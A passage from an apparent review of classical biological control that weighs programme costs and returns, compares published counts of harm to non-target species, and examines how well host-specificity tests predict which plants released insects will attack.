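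The worldwide records count introductions with no reported result as failures, which lowers the success rate. Practitioners are probably also more likely to publish successes than failures, and some reported control soon after a release when it later proved incomplete, both of which would raise the rate. The share of introductions against insect pests that established and gave control rose steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s. More than half of those in the 1990s established, probably because practitioners had studied the agents more carefully.

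Most failed agents die out, so they cost money but pose little continuing risk. A worse outcome is an agent that settles permanently without controlling its target. This happened with 1,387 introductions against insect pests, counting those with no reported effect. They make up 23 percent of the total, more than twice the share that succeeded. Such agents can still harm other species while providing little benefit, as the knapweed gall flies did by becoming food for mice.

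### Counting the failures in the returns

Zeddies and colleagues counted only the cassava programme's own costs. That is the right way to measure whether this programme paid off, but it does not give the return to expect from the next one. If programmes control three pests in ten, and failures cost as much as successes, each success would have to cover its own costs and those of more than two failures. The cassava programme's benefit-cost ratio would then fall from 199 to about 60.

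Even that figure would be too high for a typical programme, because few pests threaten a staple crop on 9 million hectares. Wyckhuys et al. cite benefit-to-cost ratios from 5 to more than 1,000, but note that people do not routinely assess the economics of these programmes. Evaluators are likely to pick programmes that worked, so an average of published ratios would be a poor guide to the average release.

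The rare large successes can still pay for the programmes that fail. At the lowest cassava price, the wasp produced enough benefit to pay for 198 other programmes of the same cost, even if all of them failed completely. A government with a small budget could not rely on this, since it might pay for several failures and never have such a large success.

Most of these calculations also omit harm to other species, which has no market price. Zeddies and colleagues left out all environmental effects, including benefits. For the cassava wasp, the omission probably made little difference, because the wasp is a specialist with no known harmful side effects. A purely financial account of the thistle weevil would have counted the ranchers' gain from fewer musk thistles but not the decline of Platte thistle.

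### The cost of not releasing

Refusing a release also has drawbacks, which depend on what people would do instead. African smallholders did not use insecticides on cassava, so without the wasp many would have had less food or needed aid. Parts of northern Malawi suffered a food crisis when the mealybug arrived. In Thailand many growers adopted neonicotinoids, insecticides that spread through the whole plant, and often applied them as a precaution. These chemicals can also kill the pest's natural enemies and other insects. Wyckhuys et al. doubt that such spraying is worth its cost where the wasp already keeps the mealybug scarce.

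When a pest threatens wild species, delaying control can allow permanent losses. Red water fern, a floating plant from the Americas, covered many South African ponds and reservoirs by the 1990s. It altered the last habitat of a rare fish, *Sandelia bainsii*, so badly that the fish nearly became extinct. Van Driesche and colleagues report that a North American weevil released in 1997 soon controlled the fern wherever it grew, and the affected waters recovered.

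Deciding against a release means losing a benefit only if the agent would have worked. Past releases suggest that an untried insect has roughly a one in ten chance of working, so a pest's damage alone does not justify releasing whatever natural enemy is available. An agent that has already succeeded elsewhere has a much better chance, as the cassava wasp did when Thailand imported it from Benin. Careful testing of such agents need not take long. On St Helena, the first release came two years after the scale insect was discovered, and about 300 of the 2,500 gumwood trees died before the outbreak ended.

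## How often releases have harmed other species

Biologists have argued since the 1980s about how often releases harm other species, which famous failures and successes cannot show. In articles from 1983 and 1991, Howarth described damage that introduced natural enemies had done to native species in Hawaii. Van Lenteren and Bueno credit him with changing how people assess the risk, but add that other researchers seriously criticised his interpretation of the data.

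Simberloff and Stiling (1996), in *How Risky Is Biological-Control*, reviewed the literature and found few documented cases of harm relative to the number of releases. They did not accept this as evidence of safety, because hardly anyone monitored non-target species, especially far from release sites, and people usually discovered harm only through a remarkable series of coincidences. They argued that an agent should be "guilty until proven innocent". In a second article that year, *Risks of Species Introduced for Biological-Control*, they suggested that known problems might be a small part of the total.

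Practitioners replied that serious harm was rare and that most of it would have been detected. Suckling and Sforza claim a safety record of more than 99 percent for weed control. Both sides agree that few cases of serious harm are on record, but they disagree about how many went unrecorded. Thomas and Willis, in *Biocontrol*, criticized both sides, arguing that advocates often rejected evidence of harm and that critics seldom proposed workable solutions.

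### The main counts

Nobody has counted harm across all of biological control by one standard. Hinz and colleagues reviewed agents released against weeds worldwide, as did Suckling and Sforza. Frank and McCoy (2007), in *The risk of classical biological control in Florida*, assessed 60 agents that had established in the state, 49 that attack insects and 11 that attack weeds. Van Lenteren and Bueno covered natural enemies of animal pests in Latin America and the Caribbean. The last row of the table compares successes and harms worldwide for insect pests and weeds together.

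| Count | Total | What counts as harm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeds, Hinz and colleagues | 457 agent species | Any recorded attack in the field | 60 | 13.1% |
| Weeds, Hinz and colleagues | 1,517 releases | Any recorded attack in the field | 122 | 8.0% |
| Weeds, Hinz and colleagues | 457 agent species | Could reduce a plant population | 2 | 0.4% |
| Weeds, Suckling and Sforza | 512 agents | Any recorded effect | 43 | 8.4% |
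| Weeds, Suckling and Sforza | 512 agents | Population-level effect | 4 | 0.8% |
| Florida, Frank and McCoy | 60 established agents | Native species in the potential host range | 24 | 40% |
| Florida, Frank and McCoy | 60 established agents | Documented substantial effect | 0 | 0% |
| Latin America, van Lenteren and Bueno | 1,099 native and introduced enemies | Reported harm | 3 | 0.3% |
| Insects and weeds worldwide | No common total; 283 pests and weeds at least partly controlled | Well-documented decline of a native population | 10 agents | None |

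The reported shares range from zero to 40 percent mainly because studies use different thresholds for harm. In Oregon, leaf beetles released to control a wetland weed briefly became so numerous that they fed on garden roses. Hinz and colleagues count such damage as attack, but it does not show whether any wild plant is declining.

### Why the two weed counts differ

Hinz and colleagues found more agents with some recorded attack than Suckling and Sforza did, partly because they used theses, unpublished reports and information from individual researchers as well as published papers. They also included brief feeding on unrelated plants, while Suckling and Sforza left out some effects that they considered negligible, such as a beetle feeding on sunflowers. But Hinz's team were stricter in excluding agents that attacked only invasive relatives of the target.

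Suckling and Sforza also had too little information to grade 53 of the 193 cases of damage they found, each a combination of an agent, a plant and a place. Their figure of 43 agents comes from the 140 graded cases, so an agent known only from ungraded cases would have been counted among those with no known effect.

Suckling and Sforza counted 512 agents, while the later world catalogue, which covers almost the same period, lists 468 species. They took 365 species from an older catalogue and added 147 from separate lists for six countries or regions. A species new to both Australia and South Africa could be counted twice, which probably explains their higher total. Using 468 would raise the share with population-level effects only from 0.78 to 0.85 percent.

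At the higher threshold, the reviews differ on only two insects. Suckling and Sforza include the cactus moth and the thistle rosette weevil, but Hinz's team does not.

With so few cases, chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.05 to 1.6 percent for two harmful agents out of 457, and about 0.2 to 2.0 percent for four out of 512. These intervals don't account for missed cases, and using them to predict harm from new releases assumes that past agents are a random sample of future ones. Modern agents differ from those of the 1960s, so the true rate for new releases could lie outside both intervals.

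### Between a bite and a decline

In most recorded cases, the released species attacked a non-target species without shrinking its population. Hinz and colleagues divided the attacks into 132 cases by how long each was likely to last.

| Type of attack | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral damage | Agents that have stripped their target feed on unrelated plants for a few days or weeks | 19 |
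| Spillover attack | Agents feed on a relative of the target but cannot persist there without the target | 58 |
| Sustained attack | Agents can live on another plant whether or not the target is present | 43 |
| Unclear | Too little information | 12 |

Sustained attack is the most worrying type because it can continue after the target has become rare. Eighteen of the 457 agents (3.9 percent) caused it. This is probably the most useful single figure for weed agents, because it excludes brief feeding but doesn't require proof of a population decline, which few people have looked for.

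The evidence that spillover does little harm is more limited than the number of cases suggests. Hinz and colleagues know of no native population that spillover has reduced, but they cite only four papers on this, covering two agents. Catton and colleagues studied one of these agents, a weevil released in Canada in 1997 against hound's-tongue, a Eurasian weed. For three years they monitored a native relative of the weed at sites with and without hound's-tongue. The weevil's attack on the native plant did not persist where hound's-tongue was absent. The researchers' population models indicated decline (a growth rate, λ, below 1) for hound's-tongue but not for the native plant. This is good evidence about one weevil and one plant, but researchers have not made similar measurements for most other spillover cases.

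### The record for insect pests

People have released about five times as many agent species against insect pests as against weeds, but the harm these agents do to other species is much less well documented. According to Frank and McCoy, regulators in the United States seldom required host tests for agents that attack insects until the late 1990s. *Biological control of invading species* (2000) attributes this to American rules that grew out of laws against farm pests and did little to protect native insects and other invertebrates.

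Frank and McCoy sorted Florida's 60 established agents into six levels of host range, from those that live on a single species everywhere to those that live on many families. Of the 49 agents that attack insects, 24 had native species in their potential host range, compared with none of the 11 that attack weeds.

For each insect family, Frank and McCoy then estimated how many native species were at risk. Their estimates total about 50 of the state's roughly 12,500 insect species, including 17 fruit flies and 13 leaf-mining moths. But they wrote that they treated a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there was none. For example, they put the number of whiteflies at risk at zero, although they did not know whether the released wasps could find and use any native species.

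Frank and McCoy judged that fewer than 10 of the 60 agents had probably changed the numbers of a non-target species, and that fewer than four had done so substantially. Four in 60 would be 6.7 percent, several times the share for weed agents. This is an informed guess, because nobody had documented a substantial effect in Florida, though Frank and McCoy thought a diligent search might find one.

Florida's count of zero also depends on which agents are included. Frank and McCoy excluded the cactus moth and the harlequin ladybird, which both live in the state, because nobody had introduced either there for biological control. The ladybird had spread from neighbouring states where people did release it, so the count leaves out any harm in Florida from agents released elsewhere.

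The Latin American total of 1,099 is a poor denominator for a different reason. It includes hundreds of native species, which can't be used to estimate the risk of introducing a new one. Of the 452 introduced invertebrates that van Lenteren and Bueno list, only about 200 are known to have established, and one, the harlequin ladybird, had reported non-target effects. That is about 0.5 percent of established invertebrates, with a 95 percent interval from nearly zero to 2.8 percent. The other two harmful animals in the full count are the cane toad and the mongoose.

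The worldwide database of classical introductions lists no harm from any insect that established in the region, because it leaves out the one recorded case, the ladybird introduced for augmentative control. Van Lenteren and Bueno, citing Lynch and colleagues, expect that small declines in native insects often went unnoticed.

### Ten harmful agents and 283 controlled pests

Comparing 283 successes with 10 harmful agents gives a ratio of about 28 to 1, but the successes are counted by target (226 insect pests and 57 weeds) and the harms by agent. If three agents together control one weed and each harms a native species, they count as one success and three harms.

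The standards of proof for success and harm also differ. An insect pest counts as a success if practitioners judged that it was at least partly controlled in one country. Harm counts only if there is good evidence that a native population changed, and for most of the ten harmful agents that evidence comes from field experiments. The list of ten leaves out the cactus moth in the United States, the harlequin ladybird and agents that were introduced accidentally. However, it includes the mongoose, the cane toad, a mosquito-eating fish and the rosy wolfsnail. The successes include only weeds, and insect pests controlled by other insects, so a pest controlled by a toad or a fish could not have been counted.

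The researchers concluded that harmful cases were far below 1 percent. That fits if the denominator is every agent species released against insects or weeds, about 2,850 in the worldwide totals. Those totals exclude the three vertebrates and the snail, which leaves six of the ten harmful cases, or 0.2 percent. The figure cannot be a share of the 283 successes, because ten is 3.5 percent of 283. Hardly anyone has looked for population-level effects from most of these agents, so 0.2 percent counts only proven harm, and the true share may be higher.

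### Counting only the agents that survived

Many released agents die out. They may do brief damage first, but counting them makes the average agent look safer than one that establishes. Suckling and Sforza cite an estimate that 61 percent of weed agents establish. Applying that rate to Hinz's total gives about 279 established agents, so the 60 with recorded attacks would be about 21.5 percent of established agents instead of 13.1 percent of the total.

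That correction may be too large, because an agent tried in five countries has five chances to establish somewhere. Counting releases instead of agents avoids this problem. About 63 percent of introductions against weeds worldwide established. At that rate, roughly 956 of the 1,517 releases in Hinz's count would have established, and the 122 that led to an attack would be 12.8 percent of those.

Another set of figures gives almost the same rate. Hinz and colleagues had information on how common the weed agent became after 652 releases, so these agents had evidently survived. The agent became abundant after 336 releases, and 46 of those (13.7 percent) led to a recorded attack on another valued plant. It remained at moderate or low numbers after the other 316, and 39 of those (12.3 percent) led to an attack. In total, 85 of the 652 releases led to an attack, which is 13 percent, or about one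 in eight.

Hinz and colleagues found that abundant agents were no more likely than less abundant ones to attack other plants. They considered this reassuring because it suggests that success does not widen an agent's diet. But they recorded only whether an attack happened, so ten beetles on a native plant would count the same as ten million. The result therefore cannot show that abundance makes no difference to the damage.

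### Harm that nobody recorded

If people noticed only a fraction d of the harmful agents, the true rate is the recorded rate divided by d. The next table shows this calculation for the four agents with population-level effects in Suckling and Sforza's count. The last column is based on an assumed establishment rate of 61 percent, or about 312 of the 512 agents.

| Share of harmful agents noticed | Harmful share of all released agents | Harmful share of established agents |
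|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Half | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| A quarter | 3.1% | 5.1% |

Nobody knows the right value of d, but New Zealand's records give a rough idea of it. The country has probably searched for non-target attack more thoroughly than any other. By 2008 it had released 50 weed agents, and eight of them, or 16 percent, had attacked other valued plants. But researchers had systematically surveyed only 33 of the 50. Hinz and colleagues, citing Paynter and colleagues, report a rate of 24 percent among those 33. If the other 17 agents behaved similarly, about four of them also attacked valued plants without being recorded, and the country has found about two thirds of all the agents that did so.

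Countries that rely on chance observations have probably found a smaller share of the attacks on non-target species than New Zealand has. Worldwide, 8 percent of releases have led to a recorded attack, a third of the rate among New Zealand's surveyed agents. New Zealand's plants and weeds differ from those elsewhere, so its rate may not apply to other countries. Still, the worldwide figure for slight damage is probably far from complete.

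Both reviews rely on the argument that serious damage should be easier to notice, though Hinz and colleagues limit it to the countries most active in weed control. But the thistle weevil took about two decades to reach Platte thistle, and a similar decline in a plant nobody was already studying could easily have gone unnoticed, and the argument is even weaker for insects.

Regional differences may reflect poor monitoring or real differences in risk. Hinz and colleagues found fewer attacks than expected in Oceania and in Africa outside South Africa. They suggest that people there had less money and training for surveys, but also that many projects reused agents that had proved safe elsewhere. Australia has released more than twice as many agents as Hawaii or South Africa, yet a similar number have attacked other plants, and a lack of attention is unlikely to explain this. One likely reason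 is that Australia's native plants are less closely related to the weeds. Among releases that led to an attack, 48 percent in Australia affected native plants, compared with 87 percent in North America. A worldwide average would therefore understate the risk in a country with many native relatives of the weed.

All these counts of weed agents also leave out most indirect effects. Hinz and colleagues excluded them because so few examples are documented. *Risks of biological control for conservation purposes* says that methods for assessing indirect effects are at a very early stage and that risk assessors do not routinely consider an agent's spread beyond its intended range. According to *International and interdisciplinary meeting on non-target effects of biocontrolS*, researchers in the French network ENI-BC+ were still building a grid of about 50 pest control methods and their possible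 side effects in October 2025. Empty boxes in the grid were meant to mark gaps in knowledge, whereas the worldwide tallies count every agent without a record of harm as harmless.

### Has the record improved?

Hinz and colleagues compared weed agents from three periods: up to 1960, 1961 to 1990, and 1991 to 2008. Every measure of attack fell between the earliest period and the latest.

| Measure | Up to 1960 | 1991–2008 | P value for the trend |
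|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with any recorded attack | 18.2% | 9.9% | 0.061 |
| Releases that led to an attack | 14.8% | 5.3% | Below 0.001 |
| Agents causing sustained attack | 12% | 1% | 0.021 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true rate had never changed. For agents with any attack, it is 0.061, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and this may be too low. The paper reports a chi-square statistic of 3.51 with 2 degrees of freedom, which would give a P value of about 0.17. The printed value fits 1 degree of freedom. On this measure alone, chance remains a reasonable explanation for the decline.

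The fall in attacks per release is far too large to be due to chance, but better testing is not the only cause. Once an agent has worked safely in one country, others import it, and each repeat adds another harmless release to the total. Reusing proven agents is a sensible way to reduce risk, but the resulting fall in the rate doesn't show that new agents have become safer.

People have also had less time to notice harm from recent releases. Hinz's team, which published in 2019, left out releases after 2008 for this reason. An agent from the latest period they covered had been in the field for an average of about 18 years, while one from the 1940s had been there for more than 70. Suppose that attacks are discovered at a steady rate, with an average wait of 20 years. People would then have recorded 59 percent of the eventual attacks by agents released 18 years earlier and 97 percent of those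 by agents released 70 years earlier. With a correction for this difference, the share of agents with any attack would have fallen only from about 19 to 17 percent. If the average wait is 10 years, the corrected fall is from 18 to 12 percent, and most of the improvement is real.

Other biases could hide an improvement. Many of the earliest agents had broad diets, and hardly anyone recorded what else they ate. Researchers have studied newer agents more closely. If people missed a larger share of the old attacks on non-target species than of the recent ones, the true decline in attacks is steeper than the recorded one.

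The fall in sustained attack is better evidence of improvement. Only two agents from the latest period caused sustained attack, a moth released in 1992 and a sap-sucking bug released in 1995. Even if researchers eventually find twice as many, their share of agents from that period would be about 2 percent, well below the earlier 12 percent.

Another comparison covers only native plants in Hawaii, the continental United States and the Caribbean. In a count published in 2000, 15 of 117 agents (12.8 percent) had attacked these plants. Hinz and colleagues updated the count to 2008 and found that 20 of 211 had. The update therefore added 94 agents but only five attackers, or about 5 percent, although some of the added agents had been released only recently.

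The record of insect enemies released in Florida is less reassuring. Frank and McCoy found that agents introduced before 1980 tended to have broader host ranges than later ones. The share of agents in the two broadest categories fell from 40 percent (14 of 35) before 1980 to 20 percent (5 of 25) afterwards, but the share that could use at least one native species fell only from 43 to 36 percent.

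### The people who did the counting

Most of these tallies come from people who work in biological control. Hinz worked for CABI, which develops and tests agents, and its development fund paid for part of her work on the review. Her two co-authors helped produce the catalogue from which she took the releases. Sforza worked at a US government laboratory for biological control, and van Lenteren and Bueno belong to university laboratories that study it.

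Their experience is an advantage because much of the evidence is in unpublished reports or in the memories of people who ran the programmes, where an outsider would struggle to find it. Hinz and colleagues also made several choices that increased their count, which suggests they were not trying to minimise it. When an agent released against four weeds attacked another plant, they recorded the attack under all four releases. They also included three agents whose responsibility for the damage was uncertain.

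The reviewers' interests matter more where they had to use judgement, as when they decided which declines were serious, whether to include the cactus moth, and how likely it was that large effects had gone unnoticed. The claimed 99 percent safety record includes agents that never established and agents whose effects nobody studied. It would be more neutral to say that fewer than 1 percent of weed agents have a known population-level effect.

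Critics have also overstated the harm in some cases. Frank and McCoy pointed to a paper that listed the parasitoid fly *Compsilura* as attacking non-target species in Florida, although the fly never established there. They also corrected a claim that a wasp released against a citrus pest had displaced a native wasp. The native wasp had become less common only on the pest, an insect from Asia, and was still the dominant parasitoid of a native scale insect that lives on red cedar.

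### Why a low frequency can hide most of the damage

Counting harmful agents gives each one equal weight, but a few cause most of the serious harm. Of the 140 cases that Suckling and Sforza graded, only 11 reached the level at which populations decline. Four insects caused all 11, and the cactus moth alone caused at least seven. Releasing one agent that can attack many related species may harm many of them.

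A few serious cases can account for most of the total harm. Suppose each of the 39 agents with slight effects does 1 unit of damage and each of the four serious agents does 100. The total is 439 units, 91 percent of it from the four serious agents. Adding another 39 overlooked slight cases would raise the total by only 9 percent, while adding one overlooked serious case would raise it by 23 percent. The weights are arbitrary, and nobody has a good way to compare chewed leaves with a lost species, but any system that treats extinction as much worse than leaf damage gives a similar result.

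Estimating total damage therefore depends more on finding the few severe cases than on counting the slight ones exactly. The weed tallies are a poor source for this because they leave out released predators such as the rosy wolfsnail, which did some of the worst harm.

A low risk for each agent can also add up over a large programme. If each new agent has a 0.8 percent chance of reducing a native population, and the chances are independent, a country that releases 100 agents has a 55 percent chance of at least one such reduction. If the chance for each agent is 1.6 percent, the chance of at least one is 80 percent. Better selection can lower these figures, but a government that makes many releases should plan for an occasional failure.

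The record is least informative about very rare disasters. If one agent in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe worse than any yet seen, there would still be a 60 percent chance (0.999⁵¹²) that none of 512 past agents was of this kind. To estimate such a risk, researchers have to study what each agent can eat, where it can spread and what depends on its target.

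## How well laboratory tests predict what an agent will attack

Host-specificity tests can go wrong in two ways. A false negative is a species that researchers tested and judged safe from the agent, but that the agent attacks after release. A false positive is a species that the agent accepts as a host in a cage but would leave alone outdoors. False positives may lead a regulator to reject a safe agent. Stricter tests reduce false negatives but usually produce more false positives.

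### Choosing the plants and running the trials

Researchers cannot test every plant in a country, so in 1974 the entomologist A. J. Wapshere proposed working outwards from the target weed. Researchers start with other species in the weed's genus, then test plants from related genera, then from the rest of the family, and finally a few from other families. Related plants tend to share the traits by which a specialised insect recognises its food, so the insect should accept fewer of the plants that are more distantly related to the weed. Researchers also test important crops, whether or not they are related to the weed. Hinz and colleagues recommend adding the known food plants of the agent's close relatives and using the latest family trees based on DNA.

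In a no-choice trial, researchers confine the agent with one plant species, so it must use that plant or starve. These trials show the agent's fundamental host range. In a choice trial, researchers offer the target and other plants together to see which the agent prefers. They also put newly hatched larvae on each plant species to see how many become adults, and may check whether females that feed on that species can produce eggs. If larvae can grow on a plant but adults cannot reproduce on it, the agent may attack that plant where it grows near the target but cannot persist on it alone.

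Field surveys in the agent's home region give the best evidence of its realised host range, though only for plants that grow there. Three leaf beetles proposed against invasive nightshades in South Africa developed on aubergine and native nightshades in the laboratory. But nobody had recorded them as aubergine pests in their home region, and South Africa released them. One became abundant and heavily damaged its target. Hinz and colleagues know of only one attack on aubergines, in a private vegetable patch.

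Laboratory tests can also miss a host plant if the survey of the agent's home region was incomplete. Australia released a sap-sucking bug from Mexico, *Aconophora compressa*, against the weed lantana in 1995, and it unexpectedly attacked fiddlewood, a popular ornamental tree. Researchers later found the bug on fiddlewood in Mexico, though at low density. If they had known this earlier, they would probably have put fiddlewood on the test list.

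The next table shows invented results for a leaf beetle proposed as an agent against a weed. The last column gives the eggs laid on each plant when the target weed was in the same cage.

| Test plant | Larvae that became adults, out of 50 | Eggs per female, no choice | Eggs per female, target present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target weed | 40 | 100 | – |
| Native plant, same genus | 24 | 70 | 4 |
| Native plant, related genus | 16 | 20 | 0 |
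| Crop, same family | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Crop, another family | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither crop seems able to support the beetle, although finding no survivors among 50 larvae is consistent with a true survival rate of up to about 6 percent. Both native plants are in the beetle's fundamental range. Judging by the four eggs in the last column, the native plant in the same genus seems fairly safe, but only where the weed is growing nearby and at the right stage. A beetle that emerges before the weed has leaves, or flies to a place without the weed, is in a no-choice situation.

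Small trials detect good hosts much more reliably than poor ones. If 27 percent of larvae can survive on a plant, a trial with ten larvae has only a 4 percent chance (0.73¹⁰) of finding no survivors. A trial with 30 larvae has a 55 percent chance of finding none if only 2 percent can survive. In a study of a weevil for use in New Zealand, Withers and colleagues calculated that they would need about 300 replicates, roughly ten times the usual number there, for an 80 percent chance of detecting survival that low.

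### What the tests missed

Hinz and colleagues compared 132 cases of attack on non-target plants with what people knew before each release. In 70 cases (53 percent), the attack was predicted or could have been predicted. In 58 of the other 62, nobody had tested the plant, and the remaining four were false negatives, in which tests had wrongly indicated that the agent would not attack the plant.

The main weakness was therefore the choice of which plants to test. Hinz and colleagues argue that a better choice could have avoided more than 90 percent of the unpredicted attacks. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that trials would have revealed the risk to every untested plant and that regulators would have acted on the results. The reviewers may also have undercounted false negatives. When records did not show whether a plant had been tested, they checked tests of other agents for the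 same weed, and if those did not help, they assumed the plant had not been tested.

Assessors underestimated the severity of the attack in 21 of the 70 cases they had predicted. Nineteen of those 21 involved three insects released against thistles in North America. In the 1960s, assessors expected one of these insects, *Rhinocyllus conicus*, to do little damage to native thistles.

Lists of test plants have improved. Before 1960, researchers tested mainly crops or did no testing. Over the next three decades they added more relatives of the weed, but usually chose plants from the agent's home region. From about 1990 they increasingly tested plants native to the country of release. Untested plants accounted for 54 percent of the cases of non-target attack from releases between 1961 and 1990, but only 16 percent of those from releases between 1991 and 2008. The share of cases that tests predicted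 rose from 33 to 70 percent.

The pattern of attacks supports Wapshere's method, since 76 percent of the cases involved plants in the same family as the target. Most of the rest were brief feeding by agents that had run out of their usual food. The others came from five insects with broad diets, released against lantana between 1902 and 1960 with little or no testing. But people probably search for damage mainly on the target's relatives, which could make the pattern look stronger than it is.

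Robert Pemberton's count of 117 agents, published in 2000, showed the same pattern. Only one, a lantana bug that attacked a Hawaiian shrub, had developed on a native plant unrelated to its target. He concluded that practitioners could reduce the risk by choosing weeds with few or no close native relatives. Hinz and colleagues generally agree, but point out that many of the most damaging weeds belong to large families with many native members, such as the grasses and daisies. For some of these weeds, biological control may be the only remaining option.

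### The four false negatives

The broom seed beetle, *Bruchidius villosus*, was brought to New Zealand in 1987 to control Scotch broom. In 1999 people found it emerging from the seeds of tagasaste, a fodder shrub from the Canary Islands. Researchers had tested tagasaste before the release, but in only two replicates, both with broom in the same cage. Paynter explains in *To release or not to release?* that tagasaste flowers before broom, so beetles that emerge early from hibernation have no broom to use.

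Timing is only part of the explanation. When researchers repeated the trials in 2001 and 2002, beetles laid eggs on tagasaste even when broom was present. Beetles from the original British collection site did the same as those from New Zealand, so the insect had apparently not changed since its release. The first trials had used fewer beetles, and staff had kept them only on broom beforehand, which may have affected their choice. Field surveys in Europe could also have revealed the risk, but confusion over the beetle's identity obscured the results.

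The gorse pod moth, *Cydia succedana*, which New Zealand released to control gorse, also attacked several other introduced plants, including broom and tree lupin. The released population was a mix of English and Portuguese moths, but researchers had tested only the English ones, which accept fewer plants. When given both gorse and a related plant, bird's-foot trefoil, the Portuguese moths strongly preferred gorse, but when given only one of the plants, they laid similar numbers of eggs on either. In New Zealand, some of the moths fly when little gorse is in flower, so they often have no access to their preferred plant.

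In 1982 South Africa released an Australian gall wasp, *Trichilogaster acaciaelongifoliae*, against long-leaved wattle. In choice trials, females had tried to lay eggs on blackwood, a related timber tree, but no galls formed. When the wasp became exceptionally abundant in the field, it produced galls on blackwood, though they were stunted and the attack soon stopped. Researchers had not run a no-choice trial, and a small cage trial may not reveal what happens at such high densities.

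The fourth case was a leaf beetle, *Zygogramma bicolorata*, released in India to control parthenium, a weed in the daisy family. In tests it had not fed on sunflowers at all, but outdoors it ate their young leaves. Researchers found that parthenium pollen had blown onto the leaves and stimulated the beetles to feed. The larvae cannot develop on sunflower. The feeding did not reduce crop yields, and it declined as parthenium became scarcer.

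None of the four caused significant damage to the non-target plants. Hinz and colleagues calculate that false negatives occurred in 0.3 percent of all releases, but this is not the error rate of the tests. Researchers could calculate that rate only if they knew how many plants the tests had predicted to be safe and how many of those the agents later attacked. Few countries have searched for such attacks systematically enough to provide these figures.

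### A score for predicting attack

Paynter examined whether test results could distinguish plants that an agent would attack outdoors from those it would use only in a cage. He collected data on 23 agents released in New Zealand and 38 pairings of an agent with a test plant on which it could develop. For each pairing, he divided the agent's performance on the test plant by its performance on the target. He then checked field surveys and published records for signs of attack.

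The first results column gives the lowest score at which he found any attack. The second gives the lowest score of any plant that could sustain the agent without the target.

| Test result used for the score | Any attack | Sustained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Larval survival, no choice | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Eggs laid, no choice | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Eggs laid, choice | 0.06 | No significant relationship |
| Eggs laid, choice, without seed-feeders | 0.57 | 0.57 |
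| Larval survival × eggs laid, both no choice | 0.33 | 0.57 |

Paynter multiplied the survival and egg-laying scores because a plant must be suitable at both stages to be a good host. In the invented example, 24 larvae survived on the native plant in the same genus and 40 on the target, which gives the native plant a survival score of 24/40, or 0.6. Its egg-laying score is 70/100, or 0.7, so its combined score is 0.42, high enough that attack is a serious possibility. The native plant in the related genus scores 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so field attack is unlikely even though the beetle can develop on it.

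Choice trials gave misleadingly low scores for seed-feeding insects. Landcare Research's *Data Diving Provides Pearls of Wisdom* attributes this to the short season in which seeds are available. An insect that emerges when the target plant has no seeds cannot choose that plant, even if it strongly prefers it.

These early figures come from a conference talk. Downey and Paterson (2016), in *Encompassing the relative non-target risks from agents and their alien plant targets*, report that in the version published in 2015, the probability of attack rose from almost zero below a threshold to near certainty above it. New Zealand's regulator later used the method when it approved a leaf beetle to control tutsan, an invasive shrub. The beetle could develop on native relatives of tutsan in the laboratory, but these plants scored well below the threshold.

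The method is promising, but Paynter derived the threshold from the same data he used to test it. With only 38 combinations, the next agent could easily attack a plant that scores below the threshold. He found no serious attack on a native plant or crop in this sample, so the score helps predict whether an agent will attack a plant, but not whether the plant's population will decline.

### Safe agents that regulators might refuse

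Rejecting every agent that can develop on a valued plant would avoid many false negatives, but it would also block useful agents. New Zealand released the ragwort flea beetle in 1983 even though its larvae could develop on a native plant in no-choice trials. Paynter reports that surveys have found no attack on the native plant and that the programme was highly successful.

Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues (2014), in *Successes We May Not Have Had*, looked at five agents that had helped control major weeds in the United States with little or no environmental harm. Laboratory tests had generally predicted the risk to other plants correctly or overestimated it. The researchers compared the five with agents that the United States had recently rejected, and concluded that all five would probably be rejected today, three because they might attack economically valuable plants and two because they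 might attack threatened or endangered ones.

This shows that strict rules can exclude good agents, but not how often they do, because the researchers chose agents that had already proved successful and safe. A fair evaluation would also count the harmful agents that the same rules would have stopped, such as the thistle weevil. Nobody can directly observe the consequences of refusing an agent, because a rejected insect has no field record in the country that refused it.

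American regulators initially rejected the weevil *Ceratapion basicorne* for use against yellow starthistle, although open-field trials had shown it to be highly specific. They later approved it, and releases began in California in 2020.

deJonge, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting host-test results for classical biological control candidates*, considered whether native relatives of a proposed agent could help researchers interpret cage results better. Researchers can study those insects both in cages and outdoors to learn how far cage trials exaggerate the diet of similar species.

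### Whether agents evolve new hosts

Even accurate test results apply only to the insects tested. Their descendants could evolve to make more use of a plant already in their fundamental host range, or to use an entirely new plant. *Is host-specificity of weed biological control agents likely to evolve rapidly following establishment?* (Van Klinken and Edwards, 2002) reviewed the evidence on this for more than 350 species released against weeds.

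Insects can change their preferences quickly. At some sites in the United States, an introduced weed grew alongside the native food plant of a checkerspot butterfly. Over eight years, the share of females that preferred to lay eggs on the weed rose from less than 10 percent to more than half.

Among weed control agents, van Klinken and Edwards found only one possible case of this kind. The St John's wort beetle was released in California in 1946, and in 1975 people saw it on a related ornamental plant. Larvae from beetles collected on the ornamental survived better on it than larvae from beetles collected on the weed. But the experiment was small, and people had started planting more of the ornamental along roads, so the beetles may simply have encountered it more often.

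Van Klinken and Edwards found no recorded case of an agent gaining a completely new host. An insect that can't survive on a plant leaves no offspring there for natural selection to act on. Using a new plant may also require separate changes in how females choose a plant, how adults feed and how larvae develop. They put the chance of any particular mutation of this kind at less than one in 10 billion a year. If that figure applies to a single insect, it is less reassuring for a population of billions. They acknowledge that a new host is most plausible where a single deterrent chemical is the only barrier.

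Selection can also improve an agent's performance on a plant it already uses. Manrique and colleagues reared a moth proposed for controlling Brazilian peppertree in Florida on a native sumac for several generations, and its performance on the sumac improved. Concern about such evolution contributed to the moth's rejection. In the field, though, peppertree would also have been plentiful, so selection might have been much weaker.

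The evidence suggests that agents rarely evolve the ability to use new hosts, but few researchers have compared released agents with their original stock. Other traits can evolve. For example, tamarisk beetles evolved a different response to day length.

### Testing the enemies of insects

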